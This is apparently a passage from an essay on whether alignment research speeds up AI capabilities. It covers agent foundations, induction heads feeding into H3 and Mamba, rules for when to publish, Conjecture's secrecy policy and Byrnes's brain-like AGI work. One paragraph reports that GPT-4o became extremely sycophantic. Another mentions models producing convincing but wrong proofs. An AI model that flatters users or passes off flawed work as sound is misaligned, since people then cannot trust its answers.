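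Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, goes further and suggests that some spillover might be good. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) worries about AI that produces "slop", work that looks right but is not. When he asked language models for new proofs, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. A laboratory that relied on such a model to solve alignment might accept a convincing but wrong answer. Demski thinks it plausible that ideas from logical induction could improve the reasoning of modern AI and that people should try it. He adds in a footnote that several people he knows have long considered this a risk because it would accelerate capabilities.

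In the discussion below his post, Demski said that he expected work against slop to speed up capabilities, so his case for it does not depend on theory being far from working AI systems. He argued that the laboratories were racing anyway and that it would be better for them to race with AI that makes fewer mistakes. A critic replied that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI, and that alignment researchers gain nothing from a technique that brings useful and dangerous abilities forward by a day each. The critic said they might as well wait six months for better AI. Another participant had in mind techniques that would bring useful abilities forward by three days for every day of dangerous ones. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the ratio between the two.

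One of Demski's reasons for turning to logical induction has since weakened, because AI has become far better at proofs without any known help from it. By November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They published about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). But Demski's worry about convincing errors still applies to plans for aligning a superintelligence, which a computer cannot check line by line as it can a formal proof.

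### When AI systems do the research

Demski mentions a colleague who fears that future AIs will read everything safety researchers publish now. The most practical protection for a theory far from working systems is that few capable engineers read it, and fewer still spend months trying to make it work. An AI system could read the whole literature and test hundreds of adaptations, which would undermine this protection. If such systems had existed in 1992, the step from Q-learning to deep Q-learning might have depended only on the available hardware.

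Automation can also reduce the danger of publishing theory, because a system good enough to turn an abstract theorem into a working method may be good enough to discover the theorem. Publication would then bring the method forward only by the time the system needed to rediscover the idea, which might be weeks. The danger is greatest when AI is better at applying theories than at inventing them.

How close that stage is remains uncertain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the intelligence of modern AI mostly to one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from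 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The curve alone does not show what caused the change, because more computation, better data and better algorithms would all lower the loss. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computation accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The curve also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

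Agent foundations plays no part in any of these explanations, which supports the critics' view of where progress comes from today. The explanations do suggest that better ideas matter as well as bigger computers, and that AI has begun to supply some of those ideas. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a new test that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

Resolution wants to shorten the path from theory to practice by combining mathematical theory with experiments run largely by AI. It expects that some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied on top of existing language models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he hopes to move from proofs to small experiments, and then to tell the big laboratories which kinds of algorithm to try at scale. If Resolution succeeds, agency theory will no longer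 be far from working AI systems.

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, worries that the plan will produce a lot of capabilities progress, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are "such similar things to aim for". He wrote this after Resolution withdrew a job offer over his public political statements, but he had already shared a document about the danger during the interviews.

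Resolution intends to publish openly, after reviewing its work for dual use. Such a review might catch a dangerous theorem, but Ngo worries about the automated researcher itself. Much of what Resolution plans to build is ordinary, such as prompts and tools for existing coding agents, and the big laboratories hardly need help with that. Its attempt to teach models research judgement is more likely to help capabilities work. Resolution thinks AI models still fall short of the best human researchers in choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It wants to gather data from human experts to help models improve, and a team working on capabilities could use the same data.

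Manheim considers the theory itself low-risk, but when a reader asked whether language models could speed up theoretical safety work, he said he did not expect them to help it more than they helped capabilities. He added that if they could do such work at all, the result would be a net loss.

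## Spillover from interpretability and brain-inspired research

Capability spillover from agent foundations is hard to trace, because the effects may take decades and engineers may never say where an idea came from. It is easier to trace in two neighbouring fields. *Mechanistic interpretability* explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The other field studies how the brain learns, in order to prepare for AI that works in a similar way. Both seek understanding, as agent foundations does, but of systems that already exist, so an engineer can try out a finding about a working network within months. For the same reason, their findings probably spill over more readily than theorems about ideal reasoners. These fields are therefore a better guide to how spillover happens than to how much to expect from agent foundations.

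### From induction heads to H3

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its *attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that some heads work in pairs. A head in an early layer labels each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer, which they call an *induction head*, uses those labels to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. The induction head works even on random sequences, so it doesn't rely only on familiar phrases.

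In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning improved suddenly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They did the work for safety reasons, hoping that understanding a model's mechanisms would help people anticipate problems in more powerful ones.

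Later evidence supports them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that disabling every induction head in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

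Less than ten months after the Anthropic paper came out, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used its findings to improve a rival to the transformer, the *state space model*. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. A state space model carries forward a summary of fixed size, the state *x*, and updates it with each new token *u*:

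*x*ᵢ = **A** *x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B** *u*ᵢ

The matrix **A** controls what the model keeps, and **B** controls what it adds. Such models need little compute to process long texts, but they were worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests based on the abilities that Olsson and colleagues studied. In one, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, *associative recall*, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", sees "a" again, and has to answer 2. Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and the ability to compare tokens across the sequence.

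They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. It contains a state space model whose matrix **A** shifts the state's contents along by one place at each step, so the state holds the most recent tokens. A second state space model can hold a value for the rest of the text, and multiplications act as gates between the parts. When H3 reads "a 2", the shifting state still holds the previous token, "a", and a gate lets the 2 into the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, another gate releases the 2. This is close to what the pair of attention heads does in a transformer.

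The table compares H3 with two earlier state space models and a transformer. Random guessing would score 5% on the marker test and 25% on associative recall. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
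|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

At about 125 million parameters, H3 alone performed nearly as well as the transformer, and a hybrid with two attention layers performed better. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection called the Pile, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. The hybrid averaged 56.8% on a set of language tasks, compared with GPT-Neo's 54.6%. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

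Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for these results. The speed comes from the state space design, which is older than the discovery of induction heads. The new layer may also matter little once a model has some attention. Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the marker test, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling. The associative recall task dates from 2016, before anyone had described induction heads, so Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

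### Whether such gains reach leading models

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It predicted that neither H3 nor its successor Hyena, whose paper also credits interpretability, would shorten AI timelines much, but treated both as evidence that understanding AI systems can also make them more capable.

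Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that to Chan's knowledge none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. Chan attributed this to the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", since almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage with scale. But Chan also warned against being too reassured, because so few capability advances last that each failure is only weak evidence that later ones will fail, and a single success could have a very large effect. For example, if one such idea in fifty lasted (an invented figure), there would still be about an 82% chance that none of the first ten did.

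Mamba, a state space model released a year after H3, updates its state in a way that depends on the current token, so it can keep the state at some tokens and overwrite it at others. It performed as well as good transformers trained with the same amount of computation, and its paper again cited work on induction heads. Chan had earlier claimed that such advances would hardly ever improve leading models, but in 2024 said that this claim now seemed substantially weaker and called this line of research the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because studying how models perform toy tasks was not a new idea.

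This line of research has since held up at larger scale. According to *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works*, AI21 Labs combined Mamba and transformer layers in Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that scored about as well as the open models Llama-2 70B and Mixtral. *Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that Mamba-3 outperforms its predecessor and other strong designs of the same general type. So the claim that nothing inspired by interpretability persists with scale no longer holds, at least for hybrids. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the very best models use such layers, because the leading companies keep most details of their architectures secret.

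In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues that interpretability has already contributed a great deal. Besides H3, he cites studies of *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean, and of *register tokens*, blank tokens that improve image models by giving them somewhere to store intermediate results. His best example is *positional encoding*, the way a transformer represents the order of its tokens. Researchers studied why the early methods failed on long texts and found better ones, which certainly reached leading models and helped make today's very long inputs possible.

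Potts counts any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, including informal analysis by engineers who wanted better models. Safety was a motive for the work on induction heads but not for most work on positional encoding, so most of the positional encoding work doesn't count as capability spillover. His examples are good evidence that understanding a network helps people improve it, but much weaker evidence that alignment researchers have sped up AI.

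He is less positive about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the field had produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in the real world. Interpretability has therefore had little effect on safety so far, even if its effect on capabilities has also been small. The paper also lists ways interpretability could improve capabilities, such as skipping unnecessary computation, choosing better training data and designing components like H3.

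### When to publish

The alarm over H3 helped prompt Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, to propose a test in 2023 for deciding how widely to share interpretability research. Under their test, researchers compare how easily a result advances alignment with how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They publish widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise show it first to a few trusted people and organizations. Chan and Hobbhahn expect a few decisions to account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor results without harm would not show that a major one will be harmless.

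A recent result shows how hard the test is to apply. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the input length. A safety researcher might use this to predict when a model will gain an ability, and a developer might use it to save computation by starting with short texts. Until someone tries these uses, any comparison of how much the result helps alignment and capabilities is largely guesswork.

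Interpretability's contributions to alignment and to capabilities may also grow together. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expects that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. If he is right, interpretability has had little effect on capabilities so far mainly because it isn't very good yet, and its most valuable results will also be the most dangerous to publish.

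Even if a finding were equally useful for capabilities and alignment, it might not advance both equally. In the discussion of H3, one commenter argued that interpretability does more harm than good because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and more people work on them. Another replied that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. The number of people working on capabilities affects how soon someone uses a finding, but how much they gain from it depends on what other improvements were available.

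The first commenter also recommended focusing on what models value, and mentioned *activation additions*, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. A critic replied that narrow research can miss problems nobody knew to look for.

Nate Soares agrees that interpretability research needs to grow, but argued in 2023 that it can't stay open indefinitely. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hold it back. But if it ever succeeds enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, he expects it to produce serious capability improvements first. He therefore thinks researchers would have to start working in private before that happens. He would like them to form a network across organizations, share results freely within it, and promise not to use those results to advance capabilities.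 He also thinks that anyone campaigning for secrecy should first target openly published research that aims directly at capabilities.

This is mainly a prediction that more and more results will fail Chan and Hobbhahn's test, rather than a rejection of the test. It is hard to know when to close the field. Waiting for a dangerous result carries the same risk as Thomas Kwa's plan to go private only after impressive results, and closing early gives up the growth that Soares considers important.

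Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked on the earlier study of induction heads, gives more weight to that growth. He thinks barriers to sharing would seriously damage a young academic field, and that the value of building the field outweighs some spillover. He would rather be cautious when choosing projects, since a result too harmful to publish probably came from a project not worth doing. Another defender of openness compared interpretability tools to cars and software, which improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. This defender would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models easily. The trade is attractive if alignment research mainly needs better tools, but much less so if it mainly needs more time, as Soares argues.

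### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture had already written rules for keeping such results inside the company. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), Conjecture said it was certain that some of its alignment projects would produce dangerous insights about capabilities. It published the rules partly so that others could hold it to them.

The main reason for secrecy between colleagues is arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and the chances are independent, all of them will do so only about 21% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 74%. Conjecture therefore gives every project one of three levels of disclosure:

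- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about it.
- **Private:** members of particular groups may know, such as the company or another alignment organization.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Each secret or private project has an *access document* listing who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, acts as coordinator, with access to every project and the job of settling disputes. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. The policy favours secrecy, as MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default rule does, and any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities should begin as a secret. Publishing a private project requires agreement from all its members and approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

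Conjecture's policy is less strict in one way than the secrecy Jessica Taylor described at MIRI, since employees may generally tell colleagues that they are working on something secret. It is stricter in another way, because it also covers interest in ideas that are already public. For example, employees should not reveal that Conjecture is considering a known technique for training networks faster, since this could draw others' attention to the technique.

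Readers welcomed the policy but found problems. One called it more of a process document than a guide to whether a particular idea is dangerous, and why. The policy's five examples are all about training networks faster or showing interest in doing so. They would not have helped anyone judge the work on induction heads, which described how existing models behave and only later helped other people design a new one. Leahy and the project leaders would have to make that judgement themselves. Another reader pointed out that a secret gets harder to release as more people learn it, because everyone who knows it has to agree before it becomes private. A third worried that a busy coordinator would slow down every project.

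Conjecture seems to have kept the policy largely unchanged. A later version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), is still dated July 2022 and has the same levels, access documents and coordinator. The visible changes are small. In one place, Conjecture replaced the names of the coordinator's successors with job titles, and it removed a list of suggested outside reviewers but still requires consulting some. Neither version reports how many projects became secret or whether anything leaked. Conjecture promised a review every quarter, but one reader who hoped for a public update noted that the company might struggle to give one without leaking something.

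### Byrnes and the algorithms of the brain

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI that learns and thinks roughly as the human brain does. This research could directly advance AI capabilities, because a full account of how the brain learns might amount to instructions for building such an AI.

Byrnes's description of the brain suggests dividing brain-inspired research into work on learning and work on reward. On his account, the cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem provide a *reward function* that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. All human motives, including compassion, ultimately come from that function. Programmers who build a brain-like AGI will also have to write a reward function, and if they write the wrong one, the AGI will not care whether people live or die. Byrnes concentrates on what reward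 function they should write. Answering this requires a general understanding of how the cortex learns, but perhaps not enough detail to build one.

Separating work on learning algorithms from work on reward functions is useful because the learning algorithms are more dangerous on their own. Byrnes fears an efficient learning algorithm with a careless reward function, whereas a theory of the reward function for compassion can't be used until someone has a learning algorithm to pair it with. Publishing work on rewards while withholding the details of learning would therefore be a clear case of differential technological development.

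Such withholding can leave important disagreements unexamined. One reader disagreed with Byrnes's view that brain-like AGI is unlikely to progress slowly, and expected such systems to work badly for a long time before they worked well. But the reader did not ask for Byrnes's reasons, having judged that sharing them would be an information hazard, though Byrnes had not said so. The disagreement matters because the speed of progress determines how much warning people will have and how long they can experiment on weak systems.

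A better theory of rewards, like a better theory of learning, could advance capabilities, because developers of reinforcement learning design reward functions to make AI more useful. Byrnes argues that an AGI with no preferences about the future would achieve little and lose out to competitors. Public arguments that brain-like algorithms can do what language models can't may also encourage people to build those algorithms, even if the arguments include no technical details. That risk is probably small, since neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins have long promoted similar ideas about the cortex.

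In 2026 Byrnes revised the introductory series that sets out this research. The new version, announced in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, keeps the division and puts more emphasis on rewards. It makes reward function design a priority for alignment research, alongside the study of human social instincts. The announcement's highlights include no new rule about which details to withhold.

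In the revision, Byrnes also warns against relying on interpretability to make brain-like AGI safe. Even if researchers could understand one entry in such a system's model of the world, they would have millions more to examine, and the system would keep learning and changing as it ran. Pausing it for each inspection would put a careful company behind a competitor that ran its system at full speed. Byrnes still supports interpretability as part of a larger plan, but these problems would limit how much it contributes to safety, while developers could use the same findings to improve their systems.
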